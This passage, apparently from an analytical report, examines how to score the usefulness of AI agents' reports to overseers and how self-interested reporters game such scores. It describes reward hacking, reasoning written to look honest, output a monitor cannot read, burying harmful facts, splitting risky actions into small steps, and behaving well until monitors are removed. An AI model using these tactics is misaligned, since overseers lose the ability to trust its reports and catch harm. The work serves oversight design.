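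But people did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. When its probability was 50%, they got 62% right, while following the AI would have meant guessing.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the underuse almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own evidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The paper contrasts this with the radiologist study, which attributed underuse to too little confidence in the AI. Training that tells people how accurate an AI is will do little for someone who already believes it is accurate but overestimates their own judgment.

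The best policy they found was to let the AI decide when it was confident and leave the other statements to people. Showing people the AI's probability for those statements made almost no further difference. The AI in the experiment was GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, they estimate that the best combination of people and AI would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. Handing decisions to the AI is less attractive when an overseer's advice comes from the system it is supposed to oversee.

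### How sure the AI should sound

If people give a probability too much or too little weight, a designer might adjust the probability to compensate, but experiments have produced conflicting results about which way to adjust it.

Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* describes research in which people tended to ignore AI advice given with only 60% to 70% confidence, even when they would have done better to follow it. They made better decisions when the advice was presented with more confidence than was warranted.

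In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, published in November 2026, an underconfident AI was more useful. The 300 participants looked at images of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was cancerous. They practised with an AI that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. A second group saw corrected probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only "cancerous" or "not cancerous".

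The researchers then tested everyone again without the AI. Only the group that had seen the overcautious probabilities had become better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities were closer to how often they were right. Their calibration error fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, where 0 is perfect. All three groups became slightly better at classifying cells, with no clear difference between them.

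An ideal reader would get the same value from the overcautious and corrected probabilities, because one can be converted into the other. But they had different effects on novices, who began the experiment far too confident. The group that improved seems to have learned to be less certain in general, without learning which cells were harder. The test came after the AI was gone, so it measured what people had learned from the AI rather than how well they used its advice.

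So exaggerated confidence may help people who are using advice now, while understated confidence may help them learn. Exaggeration is especially risky when harm is rare, because it pushes low probabilities closer to zero. An action with a 2% chance of harm could then appear to fall below the 1% threshold for holding it. According to the November study, designers should disclose any such adjustment and keep the accurate probability available.

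Even an accurate probability can be hard to combine with one's own judgment. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), people guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65, after seeing 21 of the cards and an AI's probability that the card was red. The AI was perfectly calibrated in all of the main groups, but the researchers showed one group a biased selection of cards so that people's confidence and the AI's were poorly matched. When people first guessed the less common colour in the pile, those in the better-matched groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the more common one. Adjusting the AI's probabilities to suit the poorly matched group improved that group's final guesses by only about 2 points.

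### When a coarser score works better

*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) points out that an algorithm choosing what to show someone has to balance how informative it is against how well that person can use it. This can justify showing less. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested this idea in *Calibrated Coarsening* with about 150 loan specialists, who averaged 12 years of experience. The specialists approved or rejected real past applications and earned a bonus for each correct decision. They saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the applicant would repay on time for some applications, and only whether this estimate was above or below a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70% for others.

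The message with the 50% threshold is a garbling of the full probability, so it can't be worth more to an ideal reader. But with it, the specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster than with the full probability, and 6 points more accurate than with no AI. The 30% and 70% thresholds did not work as well.

Less information can help a specialist who distrusts the AI a little too much. Suppose she approves an applicant with a score of 80% but wrongly rejects one with 55%. When she is told only that each score is "above 50%", she can't treat the two applicants differently. If she trusts that message enough to approve, she gets both decisions right. In the harmful-action example, an overseer might ignore a 2% chance of harm but hold an action that a monitor marks as "above the threshold for holding".

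This worked partly because the two mistakes were equally bad, which made 50% the right threshold, and partly because the specialists knew nothing useful that the AI didn't. Someone with evidence of their own needs to know whether the AI is nearly certain or barely above the threshold. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, where people did have useful information the AI lacked, a three-level signal worked about as well as the full probability, but not better.

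In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) asked people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. People were more accurate when they saw how uncertain the AI was than when they saw only its answer. However, the researchers had used the correct answers to calibrate the uncertainty display, so it may have exposed the AI's mistakes better than a real system could.

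Sometimes it may be best not to show people the AI's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analysed risk scores given to a judge deciding whether to release people before trial. It suggests giving the judge the algorithm's recommendation only in the few cases where an arrestee has many risk factors.

### Letting overseers choose their own reports

Letting overseers pick the reports they find most useful may not avoid these design problems. When the loan specialists had this choice, more than half preferred either an above-or-below message or no AI help to the full probability. Those who chose the message were willing to give up more than a third of their bonus per case to get it.

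The 50% message improved their decisions, but its average advantage in accuracy was worth only 4% of the bonus, so accuracy alone can't explain why they would pay so much. They may mostly have wanted to avoid the effort of interpreting a probability. The specialists who preferred no AI were probably giving up accuracy, because even the full probability improved decisions by about 2 points on average.

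Overconfidence is another reason not to rely on people's choices, because the people who most need a second opinion may be the least likely to ask for one. Suppose the earlier reviewer, who catches half of all harmful actions, believes they catch 95%. When they think an action is safe and the improved monitor sounds an alert, they calculate a 0.46% chance of harm and allow the action, but the true chance is 4.4%. Since the alert would never change their decision, they would see no value in it, although it could be worth 0.174 per action to them.

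People might learn which reports help them if they used the reports for long enough and found out when their own decisions were wrong, but there is little evidence either way. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, only 51 of which dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using it. An overseer who allows a harmful action may also never find out that it was harmful, and so never learn that a different report would have helped.

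A designer can instead choose a report for each person based on how well they have decided in the past. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate from their model that this would give about 45% of their specialists a different threshold and raise accuracy by a further 2.5 points on average. An overseer's past decisions are harder to score than a lender's, because loan records eventually show who repaid, while an overseer's records rarely show which of the allowed actions were harmful. A company could mix harmless copies of dangerous actions in with real actions, as Anthropic did with its testers, and check which display helps each reviewer catch the most copies without holding too many safe actions.

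## How a reporter can score high on bits and tell the overseer little

A company that pays or trains a reporter for high-scoring reports gives it a reason to raise the score by any means available. Raising the score without serving the measure's purpose is called gaming. No measure of information prevents all gaming, though more refined measures prevent the crudest tricks.

### Length rewards padding

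Many readers judge reports as if length were information. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four AI models summarise 200 newspaper articles and four AI judges compare the summaries in pairs. When a judge picked a winner, it picked the longer summary 74% of the time, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When a program held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer summary still won 57% of the time.

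People also tend to prefer longer answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 127,000 votes on a French government website where people compare two anonymous AI answers. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for formatting, vocabulary and which models wrote the answers. Zilinskas and colleagues note that this may not be a bias, since a longer answer may be more complete. In a test of spoken dialogue, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a length bias of 12.9% in human judges and 17.3% in AI judges.

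Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried to separate a preference for padding from a preference for completeness. He gave five AI judges pairs of answers in which one was nearly three times as long as the other but no better. Three judges usually preferred the padded answer, one was neutral and one slightly preferred the shorter one. When the shorter answer was instead cut off partway, all five preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 AI judges on one widely used benchmark, but warns against assuming the same for other tasks. Padding still works on some AI judges, so a company would have to test its own.

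Padding can also make people trust an answer more. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely an AI's answers were to be correct. Long explanations made people more confident than short ones, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one about 54% of the time with long explanations, and 57% of the time with only a sentence stating how sure the AI was. Guessing would give 50%.

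Training can amplify a preference for long answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes an AI model that learned to get high scores from an automatic scorer whose training data favoured long answers. The model's answers became much longer than those the scorer had seen in training.

### Surprise rewards noise

Entropy is harder to inflate with repetition. If a log contains the same sentence ten times, the last nine copies are easy to predict and add almost no surprisal. But random text is impossible to predict, so a reporter rewarded for surprisal can raise its score by adding noise.

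AI researchers encountered this problem when they tried to build curious agents. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its own prediction errors, so that it would explore what it didn't yet understand. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea in 54 games and simulations, using the surprisal of what happened next as the reward. It often worked well, and many agents learned to play games without seeing the score.

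However, if an event is truly random, even an agent with a perfect model of the world keeps receiving the event's entropy as a reward. To demonstrate this, Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. The agent took far longer to learn to reach the goal, although it sometimes succeeded. This became known as the noisy-TV problem.

An overseer that scored logs by entropy would create the same incentive. A random ten-digit number has 33 bits of entropy, more than 700 times the overseer's entire uncertainty about harm in the harmful-action example.

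The remedy is to reward only what someone can learn. Later in 1991, Schmidhuber suggested rewarding improvements in prediction rather than prediction errors. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) subtracts an estimate of the error that would remain after unlimited training, so the reward for watching pure noise falls to about zero. Its agent learned faster than three alternatives in a small simulated grid. In 2025, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* still called the general problem open.

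Mutual information makes a similar correction for reports, so random numbers earn nothing.

### Burying bad news in true detail

A reporter can still gain bits by accurately reporting things the overseer doesn't need to know. If the company scores a log by its information about everything the agent did, the reporter can raise its score by listing every library and file name, whether or not they are relevant to harm. Requiring the reporter to include the decisive fact may not help much.

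Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, models a seller who wants a consumer to buy a product. The product has an unlimited number of aspects, but only one affects how good it is for the consumer. The seller can send truthful notices about any aspect, at a small cost per notice. With a little effort, the consumer can check whether a notice concerns the relevant aspect, but has time to study at most two aspects closely.

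Suppose the consumer will buy unless they learn something bad. Further information can only prevent the sale, so the seller would prefer to send no notices. If the law requires a notice about the relevant aspect, the seller sends it along with many irrelevant ones. Persson proves that the consumer becomes worse off as notices get cheaper to send. Eventually there are so many that checking them isn't worthwhile, and the consumer buys as if the law didn't exist.

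The result depends on what the consumer would do by default. If they won't buy without good news, the seller wants them to find it and keeps the message simple. The overseer in the harmful-action example allows actions by default, so an agent that wants approval has an incentive to make bad news hard to find, as does a seller whose consumer would buy by default.

Suppose a report contains 100 facts, one of which settles whether the action is harmful, and the overseer has time to read two. If the overseer can't tell in advance which facts matter, it finds the decisive one 2% of the time. The full report still contains all 0.045 bits about harm, so it gets the maximum mutual information score. But its value to the overseer falls from 0.495 to about 0.01 per action.

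Persson cites an analysis which found that checking account disclosure statements at the ten largest American banks had a median length of 111 pages. Customers have difficulty finding the fees in a document that long, whether or not the bank meant to hide them. The length alone doesn't show intent, since lawyers may have insisted on much of the text.

Persson shows that a seller can comply with a rule requiring plain language by making the product itself more complex. For example, a landlord can split the rent into separate charges for maintenance, parking, laundry and administration. Every charge is easy to understand and the total is the same, but a tenant who has time to examine only two charges learns less about the total. If adding charges costs the landlord almost nothing, the landlord can make each one so small that no two of them would change the tenant's mind. Persson concludes that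 regulators may have to control the design of the product as well as its description.

An AI agent could similarly split a task into many small steps and describe each one accurately. If sending 1,000 customer records to one recipient is dangerous, an overseer who reads about two batches of ten may see nothing alarming. A rule for agents could require a running total or limit the number of steps in a plan.

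The consumer in Persson's model sorts the notices without help. An overseer can have software read all 100 facts, which makes it harder to bury the important ones if the software can identify them. But AI systems can also write irrelevant facts with almost no effort, and disclosure helps least in Persson's model when such facts are that easy to produce.

### Information about an output and about an attribute

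The choice of variable also matters when a monitor reads an AI model's written reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, distinguish four things:

- The prompt is the task the model receives.
- The reasoning is the text the model writes before it answers.
- The output is the model's final answer or action.
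- The attribute is what the monitor is looking for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

They assume that the attribute depends only on the prompt and the output, apart from chance. They then ask how much more accurately an ideal monitor could predict the attribute if it read the reasoning as well as the prompt. The answer is

0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(2 × I(attribute; reasoning | prompt))

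The last term is the mutual information between the attribute and the reasoning for a reader who already has the prompt. It is measured in nats, which use natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The proof compares the monitor's probabilities before and after it reads the reasoning. The gain in accuracy can't exceed the total change in these probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits that change to the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and the average divergence is the mutual information. The bound could be half as large, because one answer's probability can rise only as much as the others fall, which is at most half the total change.

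If the reasoning contains no information about the attribute, reading it can't improve accuracy. But reasoning that does contain information may not improve accuracy either. Suppose an ideal reader learns exactly as much about harm from the reasoning as from the original monitor's alerts, which is 0.0135 bits or 0.0094 nats. The published bound then allows a gain of up to 14 percentage points, but the actual gain is zero. Even after an alert, the action is 93% likely to be safe, so "safe" is always the best guess. The alerts are still worth 0.346 per action, because a 7% chance of harm is enough to justify holding an action. Accuracy can therefore miss value that a nonzero number of bits at least suggests.

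A company may not know which attributes will matter, so it may prefer to measure how much the reasoning reveals about the whole output. Anwar and colleagues show that this quantity has two parts:

I(output; reasoning | prompt) = I(attribute; reasoning | prompt) + I(output; reasoning | attribute, prompt)

The first part is information about the attribute, and the second is information about everything else in the output. Neither can be negative, so if the total is zero, the reasoning contains no information about the attribute. Monitoring can therefore help only if the reasoning contains some information about the output. That isn't sufficient, because all of the information could be in the second part, as when the reasoning reveals only which of two libraries a program will use.

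A real monitor can also fail to use available information. Anwar and colleagues divide this loss into an information gap, when the monitor misinterprets what the reasoning implies about the output, and an elicitation error, when it wrongly judges whether such an output has the attribute. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, which are not very good at hiding meaning in text. Cheating may be easier to recognise in the reasoning than in the output, a practical advantage of reading the reasoning that the theory doesn't cover.

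### Training a model to write informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues then tested whether rewarding information about the output would keep a model's reasoning useful to a monitor. They trained small language models on programming, difficult mathematics, and translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean. Each task had a flawed automatic checker, so a model could earn the full reward without doing the task properly. A monitor read the reasoning and judged whether the model was cheating. The model earned more reward when the monitor judged it honest.

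To estimate the information, the researchers had the model write 16 attempts at each problem. For each output, they calculated how much more probable it was given its own reasoning than on average given the reasoning from each of the 16 attempts. An attempt scored well if its own reasoning made its output more probable than the other attempts' reasoning did. The method requires no labels showing which attempts cheated.

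For comparison, other models earned a reward whenever the monitor's verdict matched the true label. All the models in this table also earned the ordinary task and monitor rewards:

| Task and extra reward | Information score (nats) | Monitor accuracy | Cheating | Genuine success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, none | 0.004 | 28% | 72% | 25% |
| Programming, information | 0.030 | 89% | 12% | 71% |
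| Programming, true labels | 0.016 | 94% | 5% | 79% |
| Mathematics, none | -0.160 | 6% | 97% | 1% |
| Mathematics, information | 0.069 | 94% | 1% | 19% |
| Mathematics, true labels | -0.010 | 94% | 1% | 26% |
| Lean, none | 0.023 | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Lean, information | 0.059 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| Lean, true labels | 0.018 | 81% | 6% | 32% |

(True mutual information is never negative, but this estimate of it can be.)

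Without an extra reward, the models learned to write reasoning that looked honest and then submit answers that exploited the checker. In mathematics and Lean, monitor accuracy fell sharply even when the researchers rewarded only the task and put no pressure on the reasoning. The information reward greatly reduced cheating in all three tasks. A model that wrote honest-looking reasoning for a dishonest answer lost some of this reward because its reasoning no longer indicated its output. A model that solved the problem properly could pass both the checker and the monitor and still earn a high information score.

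On cheating and monitor accuracy, the information reward nearly matched the true labels in mathematics, did somewhat worse in programming, and did much worse in Lean. In all three tasks, the models trained with the information reward had the highest information scores but solved fewer problems properly than the models trained with true labels. In Lean, their information score was more than three times that of the models trained with true labels, but the monitor was right only 51% of the time, compared with 81%. Ranking these models by their information about the output would therefore put a worse model first.

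The fall in cheating is better evidence than the monitor's accuracy. When only 12% of programs cheat, a monitor that always answers "honest" is right 88% of the time, almost the same as the 89% in the table.

### Could the reasoning just copy the output?

Anwar and colleagues worried that a model could maximise the information score by copying its output into its reasoning. The copy would contain all the information in the output, including the attribute. But it would give a monitor no information beyond the output itself, and it could leave out the reasons behind that output.

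In programming, the reasoning never contained the complete output. In mathematics it did so 76% of the time, but people and models normally state an answer at the end of a derivation, and models rewarded only for correct answers did so even more often. In Lean, the share was 53%, compared with zero for models rewarded for correct translations. Most of these copies seem to have been drafts. They began a little over halfway through the reasoning, and the model sometimes revised them. When the researchers deleted all the copied passages, the monitor's accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in every task, so copying doesn't explain the benefit.

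The reasoning did get longer than that of models rewarded for correct work, at about 1.5 times the length in programming, 1.9 times in mathematics and 5.1 times in Lean. An AI monitor needs fairly little compute to read five times as much text, but a person may not finish it.

These models might have copied more if they had known how the score worked. The researchers told a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of its reasoning that stated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. Its information score was also 26% higher, although the researchers did not consider the difference meaningful. An AI judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases. The score compares each attempt with the others, so repeating an answer raises the score little when most attempts reach the same one.

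In a more worrying case from a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded a small model for solving equations while leading the monitor to predict that it would fail. In one of five runs with the information reward, the model wrote reasoning that the monitor couldn't interpret. This run had by far the highest information score, because the researchers calculated the score from the model's own probabilities, and the model could interpret its own text. The model also got most of the equations wrong, so the method was not yet useful to it, but a more capable model might avoid that loss of accuracy.

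### Remedies and their costs

The decomposition suggests scoring information about a named attribute. The reward based on true labels does this, and it produced more genuine successes than the information reward in all three tasks. But someone has to supply the labels. Lean had no easy and reliable check, so the researchers had another AI model judge whether each translation was faithful. Someone also has to choose the attribute beforehand, and a reporter that learns to be open about cheating on tests may still say nothing useful about a data leak. Rewarding information about the whole output covers both cheating and leaks, but it also rewards irrelevant detail.

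The score should also count only what the actual reader extracts. One way to measure this is to ask the reader for a probability before and after reading, and average the improvement in its logarithmic score. An ideal reader who starts from the correct prior extracts the full mutual information, and text that the reader can't interpret scores zero. Anwar and colleagues suggest a related change for training. They would calculate the information score from the monitor's probabilities instead of the model's, though they expect this to make the score harder to estimate and to train on.

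A reader can even extract a negative number of bits. Suppose an overseer mistakes the original monitor's 80% hit rate for the chance that an alert is true, so after an alert it states an 80% chance of harm instead of 7.4%. If it interprets silence correctly, it extracts -0.083 bits per action from messages that contain 0.0135 bits. But it still holds the right actions, so it gets the monitor's full decision value. Extracted bits are a good test of whether the reader understood the report, but not of whether the report improved the decision.

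A length limit prevents padding and makes it harder to bury important facts, but the company has to enforce it. When Zarei and colleagues asked four models for a specific number of words, between 7% and 60% of first drafts came within 10% of the target. A program then counted the words and returned drafts until they complied. With lengths nearly equal, the judges showed another bias, often choosing a summary for its position on the page. Swapping the two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and layout. Combining the option to declare a tie with a prompt to reflect reduced these and related inconsistencies by 44% to 65%.

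A strict length limit can also give a reporter an excuse to leave things out. In the equation experiment, models trained without the information reward that learned to mislead the monitor usually did so by skipping steps, and their responses shrank from about 150 tokens to 100. It would therefore be safer to limit only the report that the overseer reads first, and to keep the full reasoning for a monitor that has time to read it.

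## How a reporter can exploit a measure of decision value

A reporter can sometimes get the decision it wants without padding, lying or hiding anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge.

### The prosecutor and the judge

The prior probability that a defendant is guilty is 30%. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so without evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth is. He chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to run and whom to subpoena, but the law requires him to report the full result.

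Out of every 100 defendants, his best investigation returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant with this result is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes that she then convicts. If she needed slightly more persuading, the prosecutor would design a test that implicated slightly fewer innocent people. She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

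| | No investigation | Prosecutor's investigation | Investigation that reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits about guilt | 0 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Verdicts changed | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| Correct verdicts | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Value to the judge | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The prosecutor's investigation removes about a third of the judge's uncertainty and changes most of her verdicts, but she is right no more often than before. It looks useful if we measure bits or ask whether a report could change the decision. If we count the decisions it changes, it looks twice as useful as telling her the truth. Only its decision value shows that it is worthless to her. Knowing this doesn't help the judge once she has the result, because convicting is still as good as acquitting, but it would help a court decide which investigations to pay for.

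The same method works on an overseer who holds actions by default. Suppose 3% of an agent's proposals are harmful, instead of 0.5%. With the usual threshold of 1%, an overseer without a report holds everything, for a payoff of -1,000 per 1,000 actions. An agent that wants approval could design a monitor that flags 20 of the 30 harmful actions and no safe ones. The probability of harm among the other 980 is then 1%, just low enough for the overseer to allow them. This monitor removes 59% of the uncertainty about whether an action is harmful, but the harm from the ten it misses offsets what the overseer gains by holding fewer actions, so the total payoff is still about -1,000.

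Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, in general, under the sender's best scheme, the reader is certain she is right whenever she takes the action the sender likes least. A lack of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that a reporter is on the overseer's side.

In the model, the sender fixes the investigation in advance and can't hide the result. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, notes that American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused. He also describes a model with the same outcome in which the sender publicly chooses how much to find out, then decides which verifiable findings to reveal. So a company that chooses its own safety tests can influence a regulator as much as the prosecutor influences the judge, whether or not it has to publish every result.

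### Changing what the value is calculated from

A reporter that can influence the overseer's options, probabilities or payoffs can make its own reports look more valuable or someone else's look worthless.

Suppose the overseer in the harmful-action example could also test each action on a copy of the data first, which always prevents the harm and loses only 0.2. With this third option, the improved monitor (90% hits and 5% false alarms) is worth 0.139 per action. If the monitor's vendor never mentions the option, the overseer calculates a value of 0.396, almost three times as much, and loses about 0.043 more per action than if it had used the monitor knowing about the option.

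Persson models a related contest, in which sellers compete over which products a buyer examines at all. Each seller promotes one product, and the buyer can study only a few. A seller wants the buyer's attention if the buyer would otherwise decline, but not if the buyer would have bought the product anyway. As promotion gets cheaper, sellers with worse products join in, until the buyer decides that sorting through them isn't worth the effort and randomly picks which products to study. An agent that can generate plans with almost no effort could similarly lead an overseer to pick plans to study at random by proposing 50 of them.

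A reporter can also change the overseer's prior. If an agent behaves well for long enough to convince the overseer that just 1 action in 2,000 is harmful, an alert from the improved monitor will raise the probability of harm to only 0.9%. The overseer will then see no value in the monitor and may switch it off. That is the right decision if the agent has become safer, but a mistake if the agent was behaving well only until the monitor was removed.

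Beliefs matter even more when the overseer scores each message separately. Frankel and Kamenica define the value of a piece of news as the gain from switching to the action that is now best, judged by the new probabilities. Suppose a reporter falsely persuades the overseer that an action has a 5% chance of being harmful, then proves that it is safe. The false alarm seems to be worth 4, because allowing the action has an expected loss of 5 and holding it loses 1. The correction is worth another 1, because it prevents a needless hold. The reporter scores 5 in total, although the overseer makes the same decision it would have made without either message. Frankel and Kamenica's guarantee that this scoring never rewards delay doesn't cover this case, because they assume the reporter can postpone true news but can't invent any.

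A reporter can exaggerate payoffs. The weak alert from earlier is worthless when a harmful action causes a loss of 100, but its vendor might convince the overseer that the loss is 150. The alert would then attract more attention and seem worth acting on, although acting on it would leave the overseer worse off.

A reporter told to include only relevant facts can omit damaging ones and defend each omission. Suppose an agent knows three independent facts about an action, each 1.5 times as likely if the action is harmful as if it is harmless. Any one of them alone raises the probability of harm from 0.5% to 0.75%, which wouldn't change the decision, so the agent leaves out all three. Together they raise it to 1.7%, high enough that the overseer should have held the action. An agent that tests facts one at a time can do this without dishonest intent.

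### When silence gives the reporter away

How much an overseer can learn from a self-interested reporter depends on whether the reporter can lie. Persson distinguishes hard information, which a reporter can withhold but not misrepresent, from soft information, which it can misrepresent without penalty.

With hard information, an overseer can sometimes learn everything by assuming the worst about whatever is missing. Suppose AI agents have safety ratings from 1 to 5 that they can reveal or withhold but not fake. An agent rated 5 gains by revealing its rating. The overseer then knows that any silent agent is rated 4 or lower, so an agent rated 4 should reveal its rating too, to avoid looking worse than it is. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues through agents rated 3 and 2, until only those rated 1 have nothing to gain from revealing their rating.

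Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved that full disclosure is the only reasonable outcome in a model of a salesman and a buyer. He credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. Vagueness doesn't help the salesman, because if he says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer infers that the product barely meets the standard.

The proof assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. An overseer often can't, because a missing log may be a technical fault. Suppose an agent hides the log of every harmful action, and 10% of safe actions also lack a log by accident. An action without a log then has a 4.8% chance of being harmful, so the overseer should hold it. This policy catches every harmful action but needlessly holds about 100 safe ones per 1,000, which will make it unpopular. If half of safe actions lacked a log by accident,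 the chance of harm would fall just below 1%, and the overseer should allow actions without logs. Reliable record-keeping is therefore valuable even if nobody reads most of the records, because it makes a missing log stronger evidence of harm.

Unravelling also fails when the buyer has limited attention. Milgrom shows that if the salesman has N pieces of data and the buyer can take in only k, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favourable. A sceptical buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item reported, but doesn't know how much worse. For example, if an agent's scores on 100 tests were spread evenly between 0 and 100, its best five would average about 97, but all 100 would average only 50.

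### When talk is cheap

If the reporter can say anything without penalty, the overseer can trust what it says only as far as their interests match. An agent that wants approval for every action will say whatever gets approval, so its assurances contain no information.

An agent that partly shares the overseer's interests can still communicate some information. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed a case that we can recast as an agent asking for a budget. The best budget for the overseer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and only the agent knows what it is. The agent wants $10 more than that, and each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the budget granted and the one it wants. If the overseer believed exact figures, the agent would always ask for $10 too much. The agent can credibly convey only whether the best budget is below or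 above $30, and the overseer then grants $15 or $65. When the best budget is exactly $30, the agent wants $40, which is equally far from both grants. Below $30 it prefers the smaller grant and above $30 the larger, so it has no reason to lie. If the agent wanted $25 more than the overseer, it couldn't credibly convey anything.

### Paying for advice that the overseer follows

Rewarding a reporter for accurate predictions with a proper scoring rule secures honesty when the predictions don't affect what happens. But an overseer asks for advice in order to act on it, so the reporter's predictions can affect the outcome.

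In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. The principal, who is in the overseer's position, follows the recommendation and pays the expert according to the prediction and the result. Suppose one plan has a 60% chance of succeeding and another is certain to fail. Under their version of the Brier scoring rule, an honest prediction earns an expected 0.52 for the first plan and 1 for the second. The expert therefore earns more by recommending the plan that is certain to fail and accurately predicting its failure.

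Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any payment rule that avoids such perverse incentives in effect gives or sells the expert shares in the principal's payoff. The principal can learn the expected payoff by raising the price as the expert buys more. If success is worth 1 and buying *q* shares costs *q*²/2 in total, an expert who recommends the plan with a 60% chance of success maximizes expected profit by buying 0.6 shares. This purchase reveals the 60% and earns an expected profit of 0.18, while recommending a plan that is certain to fail earns nothing.

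A proper decision scoring rule can strictly reward an expert for honestly reporting the recommended action's expected payoff, but not for honestly reporting anything else about its outcome. For example, one plan might almost always lose 1, while another has a 1% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. An overseer would want to know which plan it was getting, but no such rule gives the expert a positive reason to say, because the expected loss is about 1 either way.

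The limits also apply to panels of experts, as long as the other experts' evidence leaves open which action is best. No expert may profit from the failure of the principal's project, so the overseer can't pay a critic by letting it bet against a plan. The overseer also can't pay experts according to how much they change its mind. If two pieces of evidence imply the same expected payoff, an expert must earn the same for reporting either, even if one overturns the decision and the other leaves it unchanged. The only way Oesterheld and Conitzer see to pay more for useful information is to pay for the source in advance, in proportion to the value of information, which is what the principal would give to learn what the expert knows.

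An expert may also care which decision is made. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) shows that such an expert has an incentive to misreport unless the score compensates for this interest. To design such a score, the overseer has to know what the expert stands to gain, which is hard to find out when the expert is an AI system.

Giving an agent a share of the overseer's payoff also gives it a reason to hide damage rather than report it. If the agent causes a leak that nobody detects, it earns as much as if the action had been safe.

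### Is decision value harder to game than bits?

Decision value is harder to game if the overseer calculates it from what actually happened. The prosecutor's investigation then scores zero instead of 0.28 bits. The reporter that raised a false alarm and withdrew it also scores zero, because the two messages together changed neither the overseer's action nor its payoff.

Part of this advantage comes from using outcomes rather than from measuring decision value. An overseer can also calculate bits from outcomes by scoring stated probabilities logarithmically, and random noise won't raise that score. The remaining difference is that bits reward accuracy even when it doesn't improve the overseer's decisions.

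Decision value may be easier to manipulate than bits of information if the reporter does the calculation. Both measures depend on the prior and on which states the reporter distinguishes, but decision value also depends on the options and payoffs. Without an outcome to check against, a reporter can choose assumptions that make almost any fact decisive or irrelevant.

Checking outcomes is a slow way to catch a dishonest reporter when harm is rare. With the improved monitor, an overseer lets through an average of 0.5 harmful actions per 1,000. If the reporter concealed one more per 1,000, the average would rise to 1.5, but about 22% of batches of 1,000 would still contain no missed harm. Someone also has to decide what counts as harm, and the reporter may influence that judgment.

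*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) analyses this last problem for paid advice. A report should influence the decision, but "it must not write its own answer key". An AI judge breaks this rule if it reads an agent's own account of its success before grading the agent. Della Penna also cites evidence that AI judges favour text they generated themselves, so even a separate judge may be biased.

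Della Penna's remedy is to score the recommended action against an independently obtained outcome, whether or not the overseer followed the advice. For example, the overseer could use an independent inspection to work out the loss each available action would have caused. This fails if no one observes any outcome except that of the chosen action, because the advice then determines which outcome it is scored against.

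Della Penna also calculates how much influence over the grade an overseer can tolerate. Honesty is sure to remain the adviser's best policy if

honesty's advantage in pay > adviser's gain from steering the decision + 2 × range of pay × leakage

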